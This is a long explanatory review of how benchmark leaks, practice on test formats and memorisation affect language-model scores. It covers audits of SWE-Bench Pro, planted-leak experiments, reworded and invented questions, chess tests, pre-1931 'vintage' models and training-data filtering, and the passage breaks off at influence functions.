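OpenAI withdrew its recommendation later in 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that leading models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspect tasks. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions and confirmed 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken.

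This second audit looked at faulty tasks rather than leaks. It again found over-strict tests and incomplete descriptions, as well as descriptions that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. A score of 80.3% means that the model passed broken tasks making up at least 14% of the total by the engineers' count, or at least 8% by the agents' count. Lax tests can explain much of this overlap, but not all. In the remaining cases, the model must have met an unstated or misleading requirement by luck, by following the conventions of the surrounding code, or from memory, and the audit doesn't show which.

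Scoring errors also occur outside programming tests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used scoring program marked only about 70% of the reference solutions to one mathematics benchmark as correct. They then helped its developers fix it. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a general rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. Readers could then at least see whether a high score depends on broken or leaked tasks.

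### Planting the leak on purpose

Researchers who train a model from scratch can control exactly which test questions leak into its training data. Schaeffer and colleagues trained dozens of small models, with between 34 million and 344 million weights, on web text mixed with copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The number of copies ranged from 0 to 3,162. Up to 10 copies hardly affected the score, but at around 100 it jumped close to the maximum. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so it came from recitation. One hundred copies is also a very large amount, about 2% of all the training text for the biggest model.

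The leak affected the loss at much lower doses than the score. For each dose, the researchers fitted a curve to the models' loss on the test set:

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

Here C is the computing used for training, and C₀ and α describe how quickly the loss falls as C grows. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing would remove. Without a leak, E was 3.594, and with 316 copies it was about 0.035. Almost every model that had trained on at least one copy had a test loss below 3.594. If the curve holds indefinitely, a single copy therefore lowered the loss more than unlimited computing would have without a leak. But a single copy barely improved the score, probably because a model has to get a long run of tokens right to produce a full solution.

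Long solutions are hard to recite because errors accumulate. A model with a 99% chance of reproducing each token correctly will get through 100 tokens without an error about 37% of the time, and 400 tokens less than 2% of the time. In the experiments, the chance of getting the next token right rose as the model got further into a memorised solution. The researchers calculated that at the highest doses, this chance rose fast enough for the model to recite a solution of any length.

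Adding randomness to a model's output also helps reveal whether it is reciting memorized answers. A setting called temperature controls how often a language model picks a token other than the most likely one. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. In the largest model trained on 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

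Later training can also change the effect of a leak. Training heavily contaminated models for longer on fresh text raised their test loss, because the copies of the test became a smaller share of their training data. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate practice problems lowered the test loss of models with fewer than 10 copies but raised it for models with more. The contaminated models learned something about solving new problems, but forgetting the memorised solutions had a larger effect on their loss. If a model's test score falls after training on legitimate practice problems, it may therefore be because the model is forgetting leaked solutions.

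*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, by Bordt and colleagues (2025), found the same dilution in models of up to 1.6 billion weights. With enough further training data, a model could forget even questions it had seen 144 times. *The Contamination Paradox* notes that developers of leading models commonly train them on this much extra text. So a few copies of a test in a web-sized training set may do little harm.

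The effects of leaks late in training have less time to fade. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* took a finished model with 7 billion weights and fine-tuned it on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks. The resulting model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. The score rose from 21.7% to 40% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but didn't change on AMC 2023, another competition. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples produced a higher average than the leak did, at 61.2%.

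All of these models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the evidence on the effect of size is mixed. In the MATH experiments, larger models gained more from any given number of copies but lost that advantage more readily when trained on more fresh text. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that memory and real reasoning may interact in large models in ways their experiments could not reveal.

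### Practising for the test without seeing it

Training can also prepare a model for a test without including any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). For example, a developer might add exam-style questions to the pretraining text, or try several mixtures of text and keep the one that produces the best benchmark scores. The researchers don't regard this as malpractice, and they doubt that anyone could prevent it.

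Researchers tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Models trained after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing, by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, both gaps were about half a point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, as one would expect if the newer ones had already practised. Models trained with more computing still scored higher, so the practice hadn't simply lifted every model to the same ceiling.

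Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues confirmed this by recreating the gap with copies of the older models. After practice, the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. Giving both groups further practice closed the gaps again.

Another of their experiments suggests that practice matters more than leaks. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones on ARC, a set of school science questions, or on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The usual scoring method for both benchmarks checks which of four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation, without listing the options in the prompt. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. The questions were the same, so memory of them is unlikely to explain a lead that appeared in only one format. Without the multiple-choice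 format, the newer models' lead on MMLU shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8, which indicates that most of it had come from being better at multiple-choice tests rather than from knowing more.

Skill at an exam format is still a skill, but a narrow one that few users need. Lacking it can also hide a model's other abilities. The Pythia models, an older family, scored no better than chance on either benchmark, yet after practice they followed much the same trend as the Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

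Testers can use the equal-practice correction without knowing what a model has trained on, but they must be able to fine-tune every model in the comparison, which rules out many commercial ones. The corrected score measures how good a model is after plenty of practice, so a buyer who plans to use a model as it comes may prefer the uncorrected score.

### Hidden questions, rankings and levels

If leaks were the main reason that benchmarks stop being useful, keeping the questions private should help. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this effect in 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Their index takes the gap between the first and fifth model and divides it by the gap's standard error to get R:

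saturation = exp(−R²)

A saturation value near 1 means that the top models' scores are too close to tell the models apart. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit from privacy. The top models may also score about the same because they have mastered the task, which keeping the questions private would not prevent.

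The study found that age and the number of test questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Some of the effect of size comes from how the index is calculated. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%. With 400 questions the index is 0.86, but with 40,000 questions the same scores give 0.22, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. The smaller error is a good reason to write longer tests, but it has little to do with leaks. The effect of age has several possible explanations, since an older benchmark has had more time both to leak and to become a target for practice.

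A leak can raise scores without changing the ranking. *OpenMedEval*, a comparison of 172 openly available models on medical questions, considers the possibility that memorization raised every model's score by the same amount, while real differences determined the order. Suppose two models would score 62% and 55% on unseen questions, and a leak adds 20 points to each. Someone choosing between them would still pick the better one, but a hospital that requires 75% would accept both, with scores of 82% and 75%, even though neither is good enough.

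Leaked test questions may not affect all models equally. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* estimated that about 25% of its questions had leaked to MedGemma-27B and 12% to Llama-3.3-70B, with much smaller shares for three other models. On 200 questions that showed no sign of leaking, those two models' answer accuracy was notably lower, but their reasoning-quality scores hardly changed, and the study's main conclusions held. Such uneven leaks could still reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

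Measuring a model's absolute performance requires questions it hasn't seen, even if leaked questions rank models well enough. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the remaining information in an old, leaked benchmark comes from the few questions that are still hard and uncontaminated. These can help compare the best models, but they are too few and too hard to give a precise estimate of how well a model would do on ordinary work. Al-Lawati and colleagues would prefer benchmarks that a model can answer but cannot learn from, even if the files end up in its training text. Such a benchmark could be public without becoming less useful through leaks, though developers could still train models on the task it tests.

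## Experiments that reword, alter or invent questions

A tester who can't see a model's training text can still change the questions and see how the score changes. Rewording a question keeps its answer the same, so a model that recognises only the original wording should fail. Altering a detail changes the answer, so a model that has memorised the question should give the original answer. If the tester invents the people and places in a question, the model has no stored facts about them and has to work from whatever the tester supplies.

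The original and invented questions below come from Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, and the other two follow the same pattern.

| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born? | George Vancouver |
| Reworded | Ryan Reynolds's birthplace bears a person's name. Whose? | George Vancouver |
| Altered | Suppose Ryan Reynolds had been born in Houston. Who would be his birthplace's namesake? | Sam Houston |
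| Invented | Who is the namesake of the city where Derek Veylan was born? (The supplied pages give his birthplace as Metronis and its namesake as Altheon Metronis.) | Altheon Metronis |

To answer the altered question, a model still has to know where Houston's name comes from. The invented question requires no facts about real people or places, but it requires general knowledge, such as what a city is.

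These designs work well when the tester knows what the model has memorised, as in the planted-leak experiments on the MATH benchmark. With commercial models, nobody outside the company knows what leaked, so a fall in the score is harder to interpret.

### Rewording exam questions

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) took 100 questions from six subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. The first paraphrased the question in entirely different words. The second replaced a key name with an indirect description, so "Ryan Reynolds" would become "the actor who played Deadpool". Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

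The models' results varied widely. Qwen3-235B fell from 83.3% to 68.8% on the indirect questions, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 77.1% to 62.5%. GPT-4o improved from 58.8% to 67.7% on the paraphrases, which it had written itself. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the originals, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Since it is a strong model, the low score is probably due to a fault in how its answers were collected.

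The sample is also small. With 100 questions, each model's score has a standard error of about five percentage points. Each subject had about 17 questions, so the largest drops, 19.8 points in both law and ethics, amount to between three and four questions per model. A few faulty rewrites could produce drops of that size, and the paper describes no human check of GPT-4o's rewrites. The paper's two results tables are also inconsistent. The breakdown by model gives an average drop of 7.0 points on the indirect questions, but the breakdown by subject gives 11.5 because its average score on the original questions is higher.

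Reddy and Karmakar attribute the large score drops in law and ethics to leaks, because their web searches had found copies of many questions in related subjects. But they cite high leak rates for accounting and philosophy, while the drops were in professional law and moral scenarios. Each rate is also based on nine questions. The study is reasonable evidence that wording affects some models' scores, but weak evidence about why it does.

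### Lower scores on memorised questions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, found that three older models with 7 billion weights each did worse on questions they had memorised than on the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if memorising a test inflates the score. They gave each model MMLU questions without the answer options, along with the benchmark's name and five examples. If the model reproduced a question's options exactly, they counted that question as memorised. Between 909 and 982 of 14,006 questions qualified, depending on the model, and accuracy on these was on average 47.2% lower than on the rest.

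They concluded that models learn both by storing text and by acquiring real capability, and that the more a model memorises, the worse it is at solving problems. They also argued that the memorised questions were not simply harder, because about 93% of those Llama 2 had memorised were absent from MMLU-Pro, a more difficult selection, compared with about half of the others.

But a more mundane explanation is that the models copied the options from the five examples. In one MMLU subject, moral scenarios, every question has the same four options, so a model can do this without having memorised anything. Xu and colleagues noticed this and describe a filter that removes any question with a repeated option. The public test set has 14,042 questions, including 895 moral scenarios, so the filter should have left fewer than 13,150. But 14,006 remained, so most of the moral scenarios seem to have stayed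 in, and they could account for nearly all of the "memorised" questions. Small models have tended to score close to chance on that subject, which would explain the low accuracy.

Their later evidence has a different problem, because they selected questions in a way that guarantees a negative correlation. They placed each question on a five-by-five grid by how strongly the model had memorised it and how well the model could answer it. They then calculated correlations using only the questions in two opposite corners, one with high memorisation and low capability and the other with the reverse. For Llama 2, one such correlation was −0.78. If the two measures were unrelated and the questions were spread evenly over the grid, the correlation across these two corners would still be about −0.87.

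Memorising raised scores in the planted-leak experiments, which are better evidence on cause and effect because the researchers controlled the leak. A milder version of the claim is plausible, namely that a model can store a question's text without learning the answer or the subject. Xu and colleagues themselves found a weaker pattern in newer models.

### Worlds without stored facts

Questions that once required a supplied text can stop requiring it as models learn more. Gu and colleagues cite MuSiQue, a 2021 question set that models were supposed to be unable to answer without reference documents. Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26 out of 100 without those documents, on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

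To remove such knowledge, the researchers took a connected set of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model rename everything with a proper name. The new names were consistent with one another, so Vancouver became Metronis and George Vancouver became Altheon Metronis. The researchers also shifted the dates by 39 years. A model then wrote the facts up as more than 6,000 linked pages, and the researchers restored the real names to create a matching set about the real world. To check whether the invented pages could be recognized, they told a model that the pages described real things under false names, and removed every page whose subject it could identify.

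The paper defines the "knowledge advantage gap" as a model's score on questions about the real world minus its score on questions about the invented one. On 1,200 questions with no documents, the six models scored about 20 in the real world and close to zero in the invented one. This gap is expected because invented facts, such as Derek Veylan's birthplace, appear in no model's training text.

The results with documents are more informative. A single search raised both scores but widened the gap, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively, compared with using no documents. When the researchers gave the models ten pages that included all the necessary ones, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the models did better in the invented world. Gu and colleagues suggest that stored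 facts about real names can distract a model from the documents it has been given.

On these questions, stored knowledge mainly helped the system find the right pages and did little to help it combine the facts on them. It may have done so partly by helping the search program, which used a language model to index the pages.

Knowledge played a larger role in another task, where the models had to get from one page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. When they could see only the links, real names gave GPT-5-mini and the Kimi-K2 models an advantage of about 30 percentage points, and the others about 20. Showing them the full pages reduced this advantage by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini but did not eliminate it. A model that has learned that Ghent is in Belgium can choose a link towards Brussels without reading about either city. With real names and only the links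 visible, 48% of GPT-5-mini's steps included written reasoning that mentioned something it had not yet come across on any page.

### Familiar documents with unfamiliar details

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) gave models the relevant document every time, so search could not cause a gap. They used the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. For every article, they made ten fictitious versions with new names, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if a text mentioned fourteen casualties (nine injured and five dead), the new numbers also had to add up.

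Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and the 15 people who checked them had to correct almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that leaves the rewriting to a model.

All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the document. Familiar content therefore helped them even when they were given the text. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to these questions matched the answer for the real document, so reciting the old answer, which alteration is meant to expose, explains very little of the drop.

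Familiar content can also lower accuracy. As Tighidet and colleagues replaced more of the details, accuracy fell until about half of them were new and then partly recovered. A half-changed document might give a well-known company the wrong founder, contradicting what the model has learned, but this conflict doesn't arise when the company is entirely invented.

The overall effect is modest for the best model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 95.7% of all questions correctly with the real documents and 92.3% with the fictitious ones. The drop may still matter to someone who needs very few errors, because the error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%.

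### Harder or stranger questions

A score can also fall because the new question is harder than the old one, or worded so oddly that anyone would struggle with it. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 90% of the time. The Ryan Reynolds question has two steps, finding the birthplace and finding its namesake, so the model should answer correctly 81% of the time. Calling him "the actor who played Deadpool" adds a third step and lowers the expected score to 73%. This eight-point fall has nothing to do with memorising the original question, yet it is slightly larger than the average fall Reddy and Karmakar report for their indirect questions.

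One control is to give both versions to people who could not have memorised the original. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LingOly-TOO* with puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated words. A model that has learned Welsh can skip the reasoning in a Welsh puzzle and translate instead. The researchers therefore respelled the foreign words in 82 puzzles, using rules that experts wrote for each one to preserve the steps of the solution. In a Turkish puzzle, for instance, the vowel in a suffix depends on the vowel before it, so the respelling had to keep the matching vowels paired.

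The best models' scores fell from about 59% on the original puzzles to 48% on the respelled ones. The researchers also randomly assigned 172 people to an original or a respelled puzzle, and those given respelled puzzles did 5.7% worse. Few of these people are likely to have known the languages, so they probably did worse mostly because the new spelling is awkward.

If both figures are in percentage points, the models' scores fell about 5 points more than the people's did (11 − 5.7). This "difference in differences" suggests that awkward spelling could explain about half of the models' fall. The estimate is rough because the people saw only six puzzles, all relatively easy. The rest of the fall probably comes from knowledge of the languages more than from leaked puzzles, since scores also fell on 2025 puzzles that the Olympiad had not yet published.

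Strange-looking text may lower scores less than one would expect. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) replaced the terms in the rules of 35 games and asked models to work out the state of play several steps later. Scores fell only mildly. The drop was smallest with random strings of characters and largest with ordinary dictionary words, probably because the words' usual meanings conflicted with the rules.

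MemoReason allows a similar subtraction without human volunteers, because some of its questions only require the model to copy an answer from the document. A drop in score on these copying questions shows how much the unfamiliar details interfere with reading. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score dropped by 7.8 points on reasoning questions and 3.1 on copying questions, which leaves 4.7 points for reasoning. The score of GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI, dropped by 8.0 and 7.8 points, which leaves only 0.2. Each drop is uncertain by about three to five points either way, so the remainders are imprecise. Still, they show that two models' scores may drop by nearly the same amount for different reasons.

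### Chess positions nobody has played

Testers can vary the familiarity of chess positions by degrees. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were familiar openings that appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of expert games. Another third came from playing ten random legal moves on each side, which produced new positions that still somewhat resembled ordinary chess. For the rest, the researchers placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board.

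The chess engine Stockfish measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. Illegal moves counted as a loss of 1,000. With little or no reasoning before the answer, the models did much worse as the positions became less familiar. Gemini 3 Flash lost an average of 14 on the openings, 207 after random moves and 729 on the scattered positions. Its share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% to 8.2% and then 51.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 made illegal moves in 72.0% of the scattered positions, or 54.3% excluding the many answers that a length limit cut off.

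The researchers consider the illegal moves their best evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. A weak move might only mean that the position is difficult. Even Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program that made no illegal moves, had average losses ranging from 3.9 to 53.7 across the three sets.

But legality can also be harder to judge in some positions than in others. A player whose king is under attack, or "in check", has to deal with the attack, which makes most normally legal moves illegal. The player was in check in 54.0% of the scattered positions, compared with 3.4% of those reached by random moves and 0.4% of the openings.

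The effect of check is very large for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. In the scattered positions, it made illegal moves 21.9% of the time when in check and only 0.9% of the time otherwise. A tester can adjust for this by asking what would happen if checks were as rare as they were after random moves:

0.034 × 21.9% + 0.966 × 0.9% ≈ 1.6%

Without adjusting for how often checks occur, the rate of illegal moves is about 12%, so the frequency of checks accounts for most of the rise. GPT-5 made no illegal moves in the positions reached by random moves, so a small effect remains after the adjustment. The effect is much larger for GPT-4o, an older model. In positions without check, its rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% after random moves to 51.7% in the scattered positions.

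Pleiss and colleagues point out that people should become slower in strange positions without breaking more rules. They cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for checks in an unfamiliar notation and made errors less than 1% of the time. But nobody has tested people on these 1,500 positions, and the researchers claim only an association between familiarity and performance. Their results are fairly convincing for models that answer with little reasoning. When GPT-5 used moderate reasoning, its trouble with the rules mostly involved check, but its moves were still much weaker in the scattered positions.

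### When the score does not fall

A model whose score holds steady when the questions change may still be applying a stored method rather than reasoning from scratch. The formula for counting handshakes, for example, works just as well for guests at an invented party.

Two tests from 2024 can't rule out that a model is using a stored method. GSM-Symbolic turned school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. A model that has stored a method for each type of problem would still pass. *Reasoning or Reciting?* changed the rules of familiar tasks, for example by asking for sums in base nine. In base nine, 35 + 46 is 82, so a model that applies the usual base-ten method and answers 81 is wrong. But textbooks explain base nine too, so a model may have stored that method as well.

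The scores in both papers belong to older models, but Tighidet and colleagues applied GSM-Symbolic's approach to more recent ones. On arithmetic questions whose answers changed, the scores of six of the nine models fell by statistically significant amounts, between 4.7 and 7.2 points. The falls were larger on questions that required other kinds of inference, ranging from 7.4 to 15.7 points across all nine models. The researchers suggest that models have had much more practice at arithmetic, which is common in benchmarks and post-training data. If they are right, the smaller falls partly reflect well-practised methods, and finding out where a model learned them requires evidence from its training text.

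## Experiments on training text and on model weights

Researchers can change the text a model is trained on instead of changing the test. Some have trained models only on old books and newspapers, and others have removed a single subject from modern web text. Researchers can also start from a finished model and either trace its answers back to particular training documents or look in its weights for signs that memory and reasoning are separate.

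### A language model from 1930

The programming language Python dates from 1991, so a model trained only on text from before 1931 cannot have memorised any of it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe such a model in *Introducing talkie*. They trained talkie, which has 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.

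The researchers tested programming ability with a series of such pairs, trained with increasing amounts of computing. Every model attempted HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises in which the model reads a description of a function and writes the code. The prompt included a few complete Python functions, chosen at random, as examples. The vintage models' training text contained no Python, so they had to learn the language from the prompt. The researchers measured pass@100, the share of exercises that a model would solve at least once in 100 attempts.

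The vintage models solved far fewer exercises than their modern twins, although the share they solved rose slowly and steadily with more computing. Levine and colleagues published the results as a chart without exact figures. Its scale ends at 25%, so even the modern models seem to have solved at most about a quarter of the exercises. Pass@100 is also a generous measure, since a model with a 1% chance of solving an exercise on each attempt would still pass 63% of the time.

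Every program that the vintage models got right was either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example in the prompt. In the published example, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoder. Talkie copied the encoder and changed only a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copies code and occasionally changes a symbol could also produce the correct program by chance in 100 attempts. Levine and colleagues don't report in how many attempts Talkie made this change, which would help to tell the two explanations apart.

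The vintage models showed a little skill at a task for which they had no stored answers, though they could draw on other stored knowledge, since arithmetic, algebra and ciphers all appear in books from before 1931. The gap between these models and their twins doesn't show how much of a modern model's programming is memory, because web text that includes code supplies both facts about Python and thousands of worked examples of programming.

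On ordinary benchmarks, talkie also scored lower than its twin on average. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Part of the remaining gap may come from errors in talkie's training text. Everything printed before 1931 has to be scanned, and the scanning software makes mistakes such as "Emerald Cit4" in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventional scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. So although the two models were trained with equal computing, the twin had cleaner text as well as newer text.

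Talkie is small by current standards, and a larger vintage model might write better programs. Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than the leading models of 2026, so experiments of this kind may never show what a leading model could do without modern knowledge.

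### Checking the cutoff

The Python result also depends on the training text ending in 1930. Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as "contamination-free by construction", but the filter they built to catch anachronisms missed some documents. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion weights, had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A page about the United Nations would not teach a model Python, but traces of computing can also get into the training text. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) had to remove web addresses and fragments of HTML, the code behind web pages, from digitised collections of old texts.

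Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on about two and a half passes through 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. To test whether it and other historical models contained information from after their cutoff dates, the researchers collected 2,344 events dated 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and ran two checks.

The first measures how much each event surprises the model:

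bits per byte = −ln P / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

P is the probability that the model assigns to the description of the event and its year. Dividing by the length makes long and short descriptions comparable. A model trained on text about an event should assign its description a higher probability, which gives a lower surprise. For the historical models, surprise began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards. For Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, it stayed roughly flat and even fell a little for recent decades. Levine and colleagues had seen a similar rise for talkie with nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. But later descriptions also contain newer words, which would raise a historical model's surprise even if its training text covered the event, so the measure cannot rule out a small leak.

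For the second check, Luo and colleagues asked each model directly whether it knew of an event and when it happened. They used 1,744 events that a modern model could describe and date correctly, and had the same modern model mark the answers. Strict marking required the right year and some correct information beyond the question, while relaxed marking did not require the year. For events before its cutoff, the chat version of talkie passed 34.5% under strict marking and 53.3% under relaxed marking. For later events, it passed 0.0% and 0.9%. Of TypewriterLM's two chat versions, the one that did better under strict marking passed 6.2% (strict) and 20.3% (relaxed) before its cutoff, and 0.1% and 0.6% after it.

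The scores on events before the cutoff indicate how sensitive the check is. Under strict marking, TypewriterLM failed on about 94% of the events that its training text could have covered, so that text might also have included many later events that the model could not recall. Talkie's near-zero score after the cutoff is better evidence that its training text lacked later events, because Talkie recalled much more from before the cutoff than TypewriterLM did.

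Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to how libraries date their holdings. A catalogue may list every volume of a journal under the year the journal began, so a 1960s volume of a journal founded before 1913 could pass the filter. This is how the model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

They also found that modern benchmarks understate what historical models can do. They took questions on timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, from the common-sense test HellaSwag and had a language model rewrite some of them in the prose of the 1800s. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, which cut its lead over talkie from 15 points to less than two. The rewritten set contained only 2,048 of the 5,362 timeless questions, so a different mix of questions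 may explain some of the change. Still, a historical model's low score on a modern test may reflect unfamiliar prose as well as weak skill.

### Removing one subject

The training text of historical models differs from that of modern ones in subject matter, style and scan quality all at once. Filtering is more selective. Researchers remove one subject from modern text, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on all of the text.

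O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered hazardous biology out of training text. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a specialist list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage of more specialised text. They repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

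The researchers then tested the models on a benchmark of harmless questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46% on the original benchmark, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. That left 868 questions. In a second format, they left the options out of the prompt and checked which one the model rated most likely. Filtered models scored at chance in this format. On multiple choice, they scored worse than the unfiltered model but somewhat better than chance, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for such tests. Their scores on other school subjects, common sense and reading did not appear to drop overall.

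The filter therefore removed knowledge and left broader abilities roughly unchanged, at least as measured by the benchmarks. The models were fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original biology benchmark. The hazard questions all tested recall rather than practical problem-solving.

The researchers also ran an open-book test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and each model answered them with and without the relevant abstract. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so they could use information they had never stored. This limits filtering as a safeguard for a model with a search engine. But the researchers had told Claude to write questions that would be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. This is like giving a model the answer in the half-life test, not just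 the half-life. The result shows that the filtered models could still read, but not whether they could work anything out from facts about a subject they had never studied.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from training text by filtering individual tokens, which is more precise than deleting whole documents. A document about farming may mention food poisoning in a single sentence, so filtering by document either loses a lot of harmless text or leaves some medical content behind. Rathi and Radford trained a small program to label each token as medical or not. In one version of the method, they then replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker and excluded them from training.

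The largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions after this treatment. Scores fell slightly in biology and did not noticeably change in other subjects. When given open-ended questions about health, the models used medical words but almost never correctly. For example, one answer included the claim that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models also widened with size. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that had used about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Deleting whole documents had a much smaller effect, and the resulting model matched an unfiltered one that had used about one thirtieth of the computing. Larger models have more general skill, but here it did little to make up for the missing text, which makes sense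 because nobody could work out a drug's name by reasoning alone.

However, a medical filter removes text about procedures as well as facts. Rathi and Radford wanted theirs to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", which describes a step in a procedure. Because the experiment separates medicine from other subjects rather than knowledge from skill, it cannot show whether a filtered model that fails a clinical question lacks a fact, a method or both.

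It is also hard to say how thoroughly a filter has removed a subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text. Yet in *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's loss on such text. Suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining raised this to about 2.1 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the number used in pretraining. The studies differ in subject and model size, but the difference in measure probably matters most. A model can lower its loss by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers, whereas a knowledge test requires particular facts.

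The reverse experiment gives a model procedures without facts. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes pretraining on sequences generated by simple algorithms, which contain no information about the world. Certain kinds of sequence improved specific abilities in algorithmic reasoning. A model can evidently gain some skills from text that contains no facts to recite, although the skills here were narrow.

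### Tracing answers back to documents

Researchers can also trace a finished model's answers back to its training text without retraining it. Influence functions approximate what would have happened to an answer if one training document had counted slightly more:

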